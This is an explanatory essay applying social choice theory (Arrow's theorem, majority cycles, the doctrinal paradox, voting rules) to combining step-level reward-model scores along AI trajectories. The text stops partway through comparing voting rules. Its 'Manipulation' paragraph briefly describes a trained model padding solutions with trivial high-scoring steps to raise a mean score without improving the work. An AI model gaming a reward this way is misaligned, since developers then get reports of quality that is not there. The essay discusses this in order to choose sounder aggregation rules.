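# Aggregating disagreeing evaluations along an agent's trajectory into one preference

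## What is being aggregated, and how do evaluations of a trajectory come to disagree?

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes its solution as a series of steps. A shopping agent, a language model that acts through web pages or other tools, searches, opens results and clicks. An image generator starts from random noise and refines it into an image over many passes. The full sequence of states and actions in one such attempt is a *trajectory*, and a program can score it at many points along the way as well as at its end. These scores often disagree about which of several attempts is best. Keeping one attempt, or training a model towards the better ones, requires combining the scores into a single preference, and the method used can determine which attempts are preferred.

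Social choice theory has studied this kind of conversion since the eighteenth century, mostly with juries and electorates in mind. Its vocabulary carries over with small changes. The rival trajectories for one task are the *candidates*. An *evaluation point* is a place along a trajectory where it receives a score, and it corresponds to a voter. A *profile* is the full list of rankings or scores that the evaluation points give to the candidates. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns one ranking, one winner or a lottery over the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts two procedures as the same rule if they always give the same output for the same input.

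The analogy between evaluation points and voters is imperfect. Unlike voters, evaluation points have no interests. Their evaluations are also not independent, since the text judged at step 7 contains everything judged at step 6.

### How reasoning steps get their scores

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a trajectory, whereas an *outcome reward* is a score for the finished result alone. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a PRM as a function that takes a chain of k reasoning steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1. In practice, a PRM is usually a language model with a modified output. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a special marker follows each step, and the model computes a score at each marker using only the problem and the steps so far, so it can also score an unfinished solution.

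The meaning of the numbers depends on the labels used in training. Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is slow and expensive. Monte Carlo estimation is cheaper. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the developers count how often it reaches the correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions into steps at blank lines and ran eight completions from each step. Their "soft" label was the share of completions that succeeded, and their "hard" label was 1 if any succeeded and 0 otherwise.

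An annotator who checks step 4 estimates whether the step just taken is correct, which gives a *backward-looking score*. Counting completions gives a *forward-looking score*, an estimate of how likely the trajectory is to end well from this point. The two can disagree. If a solver expands a bracket correctly but to no purpose, and then gets into algebra it cannot finish, the backward-looking score is high and the forward-looking score is low. A slip that the solver would probably correct later gets a low backward-looking score but a high forward-looking one.

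*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) made this distinction early, calling the backward-looking quantity "reward" and the forward-looking one "value". Usage still varies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists PRMs and value functions as separate classes but adds that the boundaries are not always clear. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines its process reward as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which is a forward-looking score despite being called a reward. For tool-using agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) also uses the forward-looking quantity, which it calls "promise", and pairs it with "progress", the dependence of each step on its neighbours.

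Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, compared backward-looking and forward-looking models on a benchmark of solutions with known errors. The backward-looking model was better at detecting early errors, while the forward-looking model was better at detecting later ones. The researchers then built a model that adds the two scores, with a coefficient to set the balance.

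### How noise becomes an image, and how it gets a score

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. In the notation of Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, training starts from a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t falls as t grows, so a large t means mostly noise. The network receives x_t and learns to predict ε. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and lowers t step by step. At each step it predicts the noise, subtracts it to estimate the finished image, mixes a smaller amount of noise back in, and passes the result to the next step. Flow-matching models are closely related but use a simpler mixture, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, where x₁ is the noise and t runs from 1 down to 0.

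*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of why broad shapes appear before fine detail. Natural images concentrate their energy in low spatial frequencies, meaning large shapes and smooth gradients, while noise has equal power at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio at frequency k and time t is therefore ((1 − t)/t)² / |k|^α, where α > 0. The first factor is about 0.012 at t = 0.9 and 81 at t = 0.1. Layout emerges from the noise while that factor is still small, and texture emerges only once it is larger.

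Image reward models are trained on clean pictures and perform poorly on noisy ones. Savani and colleagues therefore score the predicted clean image at each step, after refining the prediction with five quick denoising substeps. They then train on the *gain*, the change in score from one evaluation point to the next. Gains along a trajectory add up to the last score minus the first, so training on them still rewards a better finished image.

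### Where selection and training need one preference

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of step scores into two groups: choosing or guiding answers at run time, and training by reinforcement learning. The simplest run-time use is *best-of-N*, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest aggregate score. Producing a single score per solution has proved less straightforward than *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) suggested when it called this an "important but straightforward detail". That paper multiplies the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Zeng and colleagues list three other ways to reduce the step scores to one number: taking the minimum, the last score or the average.

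*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns directly from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a reference copy of the model. A pair can't record that one output was better at early steps and worse at later ones. Developers who adapted DPO to diffusion models commonly applied the ranking of the two final images to every intermediate step, but Ren and colleagues point out that the ranking at an intermediate step can conflict with the final one.

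*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which rewards each candidate relative to others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean from each candidate's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the candidate's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. GRPO therefore needs numerical scores, whereas DPO needs only an order. GRPO can also give each step its own advantage, but this only postpones the aggregation, because the model update still sums over all the steps.

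### Three candidates, three evaluation points

Take three candidates with scores at an early, a middle and a late point. The last three columns reduce each row to one number.

| Candidate | Early | Middle | Late | Mean | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.73 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.40 | **0.90** |

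The early point ranks the candidates A, B, C. The middle point ranks them B, C, A, and the late point C, A, B. If the points vote on each pair, A beats B at the early and late points, B beats C at the early and middle points, and C beats A at the middle and late points. Every contest ends two to one, and the results form a *majority cycle*, even though each point's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. Arrow's theorem extends the problem well beyond majority voting by proving that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates meets five conditions that each look reasonable.

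Rules that use the numerical scores avoid the cycle but give different results. A has the highest mean, B the highest minimum and C the highest last score. A also has the highest product of the three scores, but its margin over B, 0.380 to 0.378, is too small to rely on. Each rule is working as intended. A developer who wants no weak step anywhere has a reason to use the minimum, and one who cares only about a trajectory's current state has a reason to use the last score.

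The mean also depends on *comparability*, meaning whether equal scores given at different points mean the same thing. Suppose the early scorer had given less extreme scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. Its ranking would be unchanged, but the mean would now pick B, with 0.75 against 0.73 for C and 0.70 for A. Real scorers may have this problem. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of eventual success, and notes that a score can preserve the correct ranking while being wrong as a probability.

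### Why the evaluation points disagree

Some disagreement is measurement noise. If two partial solutions have true success chances of 60% and 50%, and each is estimated from eight completions, the binomial distribution implies that the worse one gets the higher estimate about 25% of the time and the two tie another 18%, so the comparison is right only about 57% of the time. Hard labels are coarser still, since each of these partial solutions gets the label 1 more than 99% of the time. Completions can also mislead because, as Zhang and colleagues observed, a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step. Labels from a stronger judge contain errors too. Zeng and colleagues had a large language model look for the first wrong step in each solution. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that about 75% of the solutions were labelled correctly, compared with around 80% for the human-labelled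 dataset PRM800K.

Even perfectly accurate scores would change along a trajectory, because later scores use more information. The exact probability of success after step 4 equals the average probability after step 5 over all the ways the model might write step 5, weighted by how likely each version is. Any particular step 5 can raise or lower the probability. Candidate A's scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.80 could therefore all have been accurate when given, if the solver planned well, made a mistake and then recovered.

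Backward-looking scores are more constrained, at least when they judge everything written so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that once a solution contains an error, the correctness of individual later steps is ill-defined, because they inherit the error. It therefore labels the whole partial solution as free of error or not, and once an error appears, every later partial solution contains it too. With perfect labels, the last label would therefore always equal the worst one, so the minimum and the last score could never pick different candidates. A's recovery from 0.50 to 0.80 would then have to come from the scorer's uncertainty, not from the solution.

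Evaluations at different points may also measure different qualities. In image generation, an early score mostly reflects composition and a late one is more sensitive to texture, so a well-composed picture with smudged hands can lead early and a sharp picture with a muddled layout can lead late. *FaithMed* (2026), a method for training models in evidence-based medicine, explicitly uses different criteria for different steps. Its judge grades the first step on how well the model asks the question, a search on how well it acquires evidence, steps after a successful search on how well they appraise and apply that evidence, and the answer on a final dimension of assessment. A candidate can frame the clinical question well and then misread the trial it finds. More data would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the scores estimate different quantities.

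The remaining cause of disagreement is how much weight a score gives the future. Reinforcement learning usually sets this weight with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, a candidate that will earn 1 after ten steps is worth 0.35, and one that will earn 0.6 after two steps is worth 0.49, so the second ranks higher. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 0.90 and 0.59, and the first ranks higher. Mixing scorers that discount differently can therefore reverse a preference. With a single discount factor, the passage of time alone does not, because each step scales both values equally. Value functions for language models often use a factor of 1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some agent-training methods instead rely on discounting to penalize detours, and a purely backward-looking score gives the future no weight.

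These causes call for different treatment. Averaging cancels independent noise, but it would be an odd response to new information, which makes the older score out of date. When the scores measure different qualities, averaging implicitly decides how much texture counts relative to layout. We cannot tell from the profile alone which cause applies, and the nine numbers in the example are compatible with any of them.

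### Which point of one trajectory corresponds to which point of another?

The table of A, B and C assumes that the "middle" of one candidate corresponds to the "middle" of another. This is mostly harmless for diffusion models. Savani and colleagues, for instance, give all candidates for a prompt the same number of steps and the same initial noise, so step t has the same noise level in each. Steps in reasoning and agent trajectories don't correspond in this way. One solution may take four steps and another eleven, and step 3 may be a substitution in the first and a restatement of the problem in the second.

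The number of steps in a trajectory depends on how one divides it. *TRACES* (2026) identifies four ways to divide a model's output into steps (by token or sentence, at delimiters such as line breaks, by the model's internal signals, or by asking a model to do it) and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Social choice theory defines an aggregation rule for a fixed set of voters. If the steps are the voters, candidates with four, seven and eleven steps do not share a fixed set, so there is no profile of rankings until somebody matches steps across them.

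Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, match actions by situation instead of by step number. Their method, GiGPO, searches a group of trajectories for identical environment states, such as the same page of search results, and compares the actions taken there. In an example from WebShop, a simulated online store, one agent opens the wrong item, goes back and buys the right one, while another clicks through to the next page and fails. All three actions started from the same results page, and their discounted returns give a sensible ranking, with the right item first, the wrong item second and the next page last. The matching needs no extra attempts and, combined with a comparison of whole trajectories, improved on GRPO by more than 9% on WebShop and more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

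Two agents can be on the same page with different histories. One that has already ruled out two products is not in the same position as one that has just arrived. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, call this a comparability requirement and compare actions only where the recent observations also match. Under this strict rule, 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld had no usable comparison in their training runs, either because no other step matched or because all the matching steps had the same return. Fan and Liu fill the gap with a second signal, the estimated change in value from one state to the next. They report success rates of 71.5% on WebShop and 90.1% on ALFWorld, against 67.6% and 87.8% for the best earlier method they reran. These figures come from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

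Other papers loosen or redefine the match. *FaithMed* groups steps with similar observations and evidence. *Back to the Definition* (2026) merges steps from different trajectories into the nodes of one graph and credits each action with the difference in value between the nodes it connects. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that ordinary GRPO already does a kind of matching. When several outputs begin with the same words, the shared opening acts as a common step, and its implicit score is the mean outcome of those outputs.

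The resulting profiles are less tidy than those in an election. At a given results page, A and B may have scores while C never visited it. A trajectory that loops back to the page three times appears three times on the same ballot. Candidates that begin with the same steps necessarily tie on those steps. A rule designed for complete rankings has to handle these gaps, repeats and ties before its theoretical guarantees mean much.

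Reducing each trajectory to a single number, such as the mean, minimum, product or last of its step scores, avoids the need to match steps between trajectories. However, differences in length can still affect the comparison. Ten steps at 0.97 have a product of 0.74 and five steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.77, so the candidate with the better steps loses. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* pools the step scores of all candidates, normalises them together and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow. This also avoids matching, but a candidate with more above-average steps gets a larger sum.

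### Cycles, manipulation and arbitrary tie-breaking

A rule has *cycles* if it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Such a ranking cannot guide a choice, because every candidate loses to another. Comparing the candidates one pair at a time and dropping each loser only hides the problem. In the running example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, whereas if B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. The candidate left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner.

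*Manipulation* means getting a better result by changing the rule's inputs without improving the attempt. In elections, the manipulator is usually a voter who misreports a preference. Here it is more often the model that produces the candidates, and it needs no intention to manipulate, since training favours whatever raises the aggregate. Suppose candidate C adds three trivial steps that each score 0.95. Its mean rises from 0.67 to 0.81 and it overtakes A, though the solution is no better. This padding would not raise the minimum, which is one reason to consider using the minimum instead, though it may be open to other kinds of manipulation.

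*Arbitrary tie-breaking* occurs when something unrelated to quality decides the outcome. Ties are common with coarse scores because a score based on eight completions can take only nine values. Ties can also be unavoidable. Suppose we keep only the rankings from the running example and want a rule that treats all evaluation points alike (*anonymity*) and all candidates alike (*neutrality*). If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three rankings, but from different evaluation points. Anonymity therefore requires the same winners as before, while neutrality requires the winners to be renamed too. So if A wins, B must also win, and so must C. Any rule with both properties must declare a three-way tie, and software that returns the first maximum in a list will then pick whichever candidate the model generated first.

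## Do the impossibility theorems of social choice apply here?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some fault comparable to the cycle that majority voting produces among A, B and C. But he was thinking of citizens, and some of his theorem's conditions are less compelling when the voters are points along a trajectory.

### Arrow's theorem, with evaluation points as voters

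Take three or more candidates and a finite number of evaluation points, each of which ranks all the candidates, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on an aggregation rule:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Three candidates have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three evaluation points have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles.
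- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties. It compares every pair of candidates, and it is transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every point ranks x strictly above y, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single point whose strict preferences always appear in the result, whatever the other points prefer.
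- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the result's order of x and y depends only on how each point orders x and y.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five. Put another way, any rule that meets the other four has a dictator.

A short proof uses decisive groups. A group of points is *decisive* if, for any two candidates x and y, the result ranks x above y whenever every member does, whatever the other points prefer. By weak Pareto, all the points together form a decisive group. The proof shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a decisive group with one member, and that member is a dictator.

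The first step is to show that a group becomes decisive by winning once against full opposition. Suppose that in some profile every member of a group G ranks x above y, every other point ranks y above x, and the result ranks x above y. By independence, the same happens in every profile with that pattern. Now add a third candidate z, and take a profile in which G ranks them x, y, z while the other points rank y above both x and z. The result still has x above y, and it has y above z because every point ranks them that way. By transitivity, it also has x above z. The other points could order x and z either way, so by independence G prevails on that pair however the others rank it. The same reasoning with other candidates extends G's power to every pair.

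For the second step, suppose the early and middle points are together decisive, and take the rankings from the running example: early A, B, C; middle B, C, A; late C, A, B. The early and middle points both rank B above C, so the result does too. If the result also ranks A above C, it agrees with the early point against both others, so by the first step the early point is decisive alone. If the result does not rank A above C, then C is at least as good as A, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only the middle point ranks B above A, so in this case the middle point is decisive alone. For larger groups, we split the group in two, give one part the early ranking and the other the middle ranking, and give any points outside the group the late ranking.

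### Can an evaluation point change its mind?

The proof needs an unrestricted domain because it moves freely between profiles. This assumption is reasonable for voters, since people can hold any preferences. Theorists have long disputed whether it is reasonable for anything other than people, because they began replacing voters with criteria soon after Arrow published.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used the idea to explain why one person's preferences can be circular. In experiments, people who compared options two at a time had often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of May's explanation, such a person may be choosing whichever option is better on more criteria, which amounts to a majority vote among the criteria. Arrow himself applied the framework to industrial decisions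 with several criteria, in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud.

*Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) is the application closest to trajectories, because it concerns judging quality rather than satisfying people. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists weigh theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single algorithm for doing so is the right one. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and finds Arrow's conditions reasonable for theories. The result is more troubling than Kuhn's, because Kuhn thought many algorithms were acceptable, whereas Arrow's theorem would leave none. A developer who can't decide between the mean, the minimum and the last score has Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules. If the developer has only rankings and accepts all of Arrow's conditions, there is no acceptable rule to choose.

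The philosopher Susan Hurley had already objected to this kind of analogy in 1985. She argued that a voter might come to rank the same candidates differently, but a criterion's ranking of them is fixed, so the aggregation rule need not work for any other ranking. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) quantifies this objection with a small model of science that has seven theories and two criteria, fit to data and simplicity. Seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings, so an unrestricted domain for two criteria contains more than 2.2 billion profiles. In the model, however, the theories have only one possible ranking by simplicity, and there are only 511 possible bodies of data, so at most 511 profiles can occur. Rankings by fit are also constrained. For example, the class of straight lines can never fit the data better than the class of parabolas, because a straight line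 is a special case of a parabola.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that an unrestricted domain is inappropriate for theories but argues that the threat remains, because many smaller domains lead to the same impossibility. The economist John Weymark had partly settled the case of one rigid criterion and one free criterion. If neither criterion allows ties, some rule meets Arrow's other conditions, but among any three candidates, one criterion still dictates the order of at least one pair. The debate over whether to treat theory choice as a social choice problem is recent, according to Boyer Kassem (2026) in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, and has no agreed resolution.

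How rigid an evaluation point is depends on the scorer. Rerunning a Monte Carlo scorer on the same trajectory can change the scores, and the ranking with them. Hurley's objection therefore has little force against Monte Carlo scorers, but it has more against a trained PRM that always gives the same text the same score.

One kind of scorer severely restricts the domain. Suppose perfect backward-looking labels mark each partial solution as free of error or not. Candidate A makes its first error at step 3, B at step 7, and C makes none. The points at steps 1 and 2 rank all three equal, those at steps 3 to 6 put A last, and later ones put C first. No two points rank a pair in strictly opposite ways, so ordering the candidates by first error respects every point's strict preferences. Each point then counts as a dictator under Arrow's definition, since its strict preferences always prevail, but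 this is harmless because the points do not conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who copies whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so he is technically a dictator even though he has no influence.

### The impossibility returns within a single batch

Trained PRMs are not this orderly, and they can rank different triples of trajectories in very different ways. A developer chooses a rule before seeing the trajectories and applies it to thousands of prompts, so the variety comes from new candidates rather than new opinions about old ones. We could account for this variety by treating "candidate 1" and "candidate 2" as labels that attach to different trajectories each time. Morreau warns that this turns independence into a stronger condition, *neutrality*. Under neutrality, if the points order one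 pair of candidates the same way as another pair, the rule must also order both pairs the same way, even when the pairs come from different profiles.

Neutrality is controversial in welfare economics. Taking money from a rich person to help a poor one can produce the same pattern of preferences as taking it from a poor person to enrich a rich one, since in both cases the recipient is in favour and the other person is against. A neutral rule must then treat the two transfers alike, which the economist Paul Samuelson found unacceptable. The objection is weaker for sampled trajectories, because a program that computes a minimum or a mean has no information about the candidates beyond their evaluations.

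Assuming neutrality, Morreau proves a close relative of Arrow's theorem. He calls a domain *rich* if every possible pattern of rankings over three candidates occurs for some three candidates in some profile. If the domain is rich and there are finitely many criteria, no rule that always produces a ranking satisfies neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Even a small domain can be rich, and Morreau constructs one in his model of science with only twelve theories and 52 bodies of data.

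The impossibility can arise even within a single profile. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved *single-profile* versions of the theorem, which apply neutrality within one profile without comparing it with other profiles. The proof above adapts easily by moving between triples of candidates in the same batch instead of between profiles. Three evaluation points without ties can rank three candidates in 6³ = 216 ways, or 36 if we ignore the candidates' names. A batch of 64 candidates contains 41,664 triples, so it could well include all 36 patterns, although the rarer ones may be missing if the points usually agree.

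A single-profile dictator is less worrying than Arrow's, because it may just be the point that happened to agree with the result of every comparison in that batch. But a program that also treats different prompts alike would follow the same point every time. Developers could avoid this by relaxing neutrality between kinds of task. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics, and early steps might similarly deserve more weight in a geometry proof than in a sum. However, if the candidates for one kind of task are varied enough, the impossibility applies to that kind of task on its own.

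### Is a dictator so bad?

Keeping only the last score makes the last evaluation point a dictator. That would be indefensible in an election, but the last evaluation in a trajectory draws on all the information available to the earlier ones, and more. If its forward-looking score were exactly accurate, the earlier scores would be redundant, and we should not want to require non-dictatorship.

Okasha considers a similar escape for science. A strict empiricist might rank theories by their fit to data and use the other criteria only to break ties. This is a *serial dictatorship*, in which criteria apply in a fixed order, each breaking only the ties left by earlier ones. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. Okasha objects that nobody knows which criterion should come second or third. He also objects that real data contain noise, so always preferring the best fit favours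 complicated theories that have fitted the noise.

The first objection matters less for trajectories, because the points can be ranked by time, starting with the last. The second still applies, because with a dictator, a lead of any size at the last point overrides every earlier point, however likely it is to be noise. If a partial solution has a true success rate of 50%, for example, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The argument for a dictator also assumes that all the points estimate the same quantity, so it gives little support for letting a late score for texture override an early score for layout.

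### What follows from giving up transitivity?

Arrow at first required a transitive result because he thought rational choice demanded it. After James Buchanan objected that a group need not have the rationality of a person, Arrow gave the more practical reason that the outcome should not depend on the route taken to it.

In 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott formalized this idea as *path independence*. Suppose we divide the candidates into smaller sets, choose the best from each, and then choose among those winners. The choice is path independent if every division gives the same final winner. Majority voting fails this test in the running example, where the order of the comparisons determined the winner. The problem can arise even if nobody chooses an order. If a developer spreads 64 candidates over eight machines and then compares the eight local winners,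 a cyclic rule could make the outcome depend on which candidates went to which machine.

Path independence requires only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive, so A can tie with both B and C even though B ranks above C. Amartya Sen found a rule that meets this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions. But Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule is an *oligarchy*, meaning that some group of voters gets its way whenever its members all strictly agree, and each member can veto any strict preference that opposes that member's own. If all three points in the running example form the oligarchy, every pair is tied. If only the early and middle points do, B ranks above C and A ties with both.

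In best-of-N, an oligarchy leaves many candidates tied when the points disagree, which is when the developer most needs a decision. The same behaviour can be useful in DPO, which doesn't need a complete ranking. A developer could train only on pairs that every evaluation point orders the same way, but this would discard data. If the points ordered each pair independently and at random, three points would all agree on 25% of pairs and ten points on 0.2%. Real evaluation points agree much more often, but the remaining pairs will still tend to be the easy ones.

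Asking only for a winner instead of a full ranking does not help much. Okasha notes that similar impossibility results reappear once the choice has to meet fairly mild consistency requirements.

### Three judges, two steps and one trajectory

A second impossibility can arise even when several judges check a single trajectory, with no rival candidates. Suppose three judges mark two steps, and a trajectory is acceptable only if both steps are good.

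| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | good | good | accept |
| Judge 2 | good | bad | reject |
| Judge 3 | bad | good | reject |
| Majority | good | good | reject |

A majority of judges can approve each step of a trajectory while a majority rejects the trajectory as a whole. This is the *doctrinal paradox*. The name comes from law, where the propositions are points of legal doctrine and the conclusion is a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the formal study of such cases to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who in 1986 discussed how courts decide. With three judges and three steps, if each judge objects to a different step, every step passes by two votes to one, yet all three judges reject the trajectory.

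Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more judges who consider at least two logically independent propositions and their conjunction (here, "step 1 is good", "step 2 is good" and "both are good"), along with the negation of each. No rule for combining the judgments meets all four of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of judgments, provided each judge is consistent and gives a verdict on everything.
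- It treats all judges alike (*anonymity*).
- Its verdict on a proposition depends only on the judges' verdicts on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition (*systematicity*).
- Its own verdicts are complete and logically consistent.

The table is almost a proof for three judges. Exactly two judges accept "step 1 is good", two accept "step 2 is good", and two accept "the steps are not both good". By anonymity and systematicity, the rule must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. It cannot accept all three, because they are jointly inconsistent. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that each step is bad and that both are good, which is also a contradiction.

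The conditions cannot all hold, and in practice developers give up systematicity. A developer either combines the judges' marks at each step and derives the verdict on the trajectory, or has each judge reach an overall verdict and combines those. The first order is never stricter than the second, since a majority that accepts the whole trajectory also accepts every step. The order also matters for numerical scores. Suppose three judges score two steps, with 0.9 for "good" and 0.2 for "bad". One judge marks both steps good, and the other two each mark a different step bad. Averaging over the judges first gives each step 0.67, so the minimum over steps is 0.67. Taking each judge's minimum first and then averaging gives 0.43. With a pass mark of 0.5, the trajectory passes under the first order and fails under the second. Only some combinations give the same result in either order, such as using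 the plain mean over both judges and steps.

Combining the judges' marks on each step before combining across steps makes better use of the judges' independence. For example, if three judges check a flawless ten-step solution and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly marking any given step as bad, the step-by-step method accepts the solution 93% of the time, while a vote on the judges' overall verdicts accepts it only 65% of the time. However, the step-by-step method also accepts more flawed solutions. If one step is wrong and each judge misses it 20% of the time, it accepts the solution in about 10% of cases, against 4% for the vote on overall verdicts.

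Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as voters are added, but if each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Our judges are right about any single good step 95% of the time. Over 14 steps, however, each has only a 49% chance of passing a flawless solution, so adding more such judges and voting on their overall verdicts would make wrongful rejection more likely. The calculation assumes the judges err independently, which is doubtful if they share a base model.

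The paradox disappears if judges mark everything written so far instead of each step separately. Judge 3 found an error in step 1, so they must also mark the solution as bad at step 2. The majority then approves the solution after step 1 and rejects it after step 2, which agrees with the vote on the whole trajectory. This removes the inconsistency by always giving the stricter verdict, so it no longer tolerates scattered mistakes as step-by-step voting does.

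### Which conditions can a developer give up?

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more candidates. A developer who generates exactly two outputs per prompt for DPO can let the evaluation points vote on them without risking a cycle. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and responds positively to changes in the votes. With three or more outputs for the same prompt, majority voting can produce cycles.

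For larger batches, weak Pareto is the condition to keep. If one trajectory is ranked higher at every evaluation point, only something outside the scores could justify picking another. Popular rules can still come close to violating this condition when trajectories differ in length, as the product did earlier when it ranked the solution with the better steps lower.

Independence is the easiest to give up, and many training methods already do so. Suppose a developer divides the scores at each point by the group's standard deviation at that point before adding them. A scores 0.8 early and 0.6 late, and B scores 0.6 early and 0.8 late. If a third candidate scores 0.1 early and 0.7 late, the early scores are more spread out than the late ones. A's early lead then counts for only 0.7 standard deviations and B's late lead counts for 2.4, so B beats A. If the third candidate instead scores 0.7 early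 and 0.1 late, A beats B by the same margin, even though A's and B's own scores are the same as before.

Violations of independence matter less if they are rare. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, replace the pass-or-fail test of independence with a measure from 0 to 1. They remove each candidate in turn, apply the rule again, and count how many swaps of neighbouring candidates separate the new ranking from the old. A score of 0.9 means that removing a candidate changes the order of the others, on average, by a tenth of a complete reversal. They compared five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda count, which awards points according to each candidate's position in each ranking, scored highest on this measure and on a second measure of how well the result respects majority preferences. Arrow's theorem still implies that any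 rule that scores 1 on every possible set of rankings, and never overrides a unanimous preference, is a dictatorship.

Those elections had far more voters than a trajectory has evaluation points, so the figures do not transfer directly. A developer can still run the same test by deleting each candidate from stored batches and reapplying the rule, which takes almost no computation. In best-of-N with a fixed batch, occasional reversals lower in the ranking are tolerable. They are more serious if the number of candidates varies between prompts, or if a weak extra candidate regularly changes the winner.

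The remaining option is to use more than rankings. Most trajectory scorers produce numbers, but Arrow's framework discards the size of the differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sen's finding that knowing how strongly each voter prefers one option to another is not enough to escape the impossibility, because those differences must also be comparable between voters. For trajectories, that means knowing whether a gain of 0.1 at an early point offsets a loss of 0.1 at a late one.

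## Which voting rules avoid cycles, and what do they cost?

A developer who doubts that early and late scores are comparable can discard the numbers and keep only the ranking at each evaluation point. Majority voting on those rankings can produce a cycle. Several other voting rules never produce cycles, but by Arrow's theorem each must violate one of his other conditions, nearly always independence of irrelevant alternatives.

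### Six rules on one profile

Suppose seven evaluation points rank three candidates. Three points rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

*Pairwise majority* puts one candidate above another if more points rank it higher. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, which is a cycle. Unlike in the three-point example, one win in this cycle, C's over A, is narrower than the other two.

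The *Borda count* gives a candidate one mark for each rival it outranks at each evaluation point. A outranks two rivals at three points and one rival at two points, so it gets 8 marks. B gets 7 and C gets 6. Ranking candidates by their totals cannot produce a cycle, and it gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

*Copeland's rule* scores each candidate by its majority wins minus its losses. All three candidates have one win and one loss, so they tie. The rule ignores margins, so a win by 4 to 3 counts as much as a win by 7 to 0.

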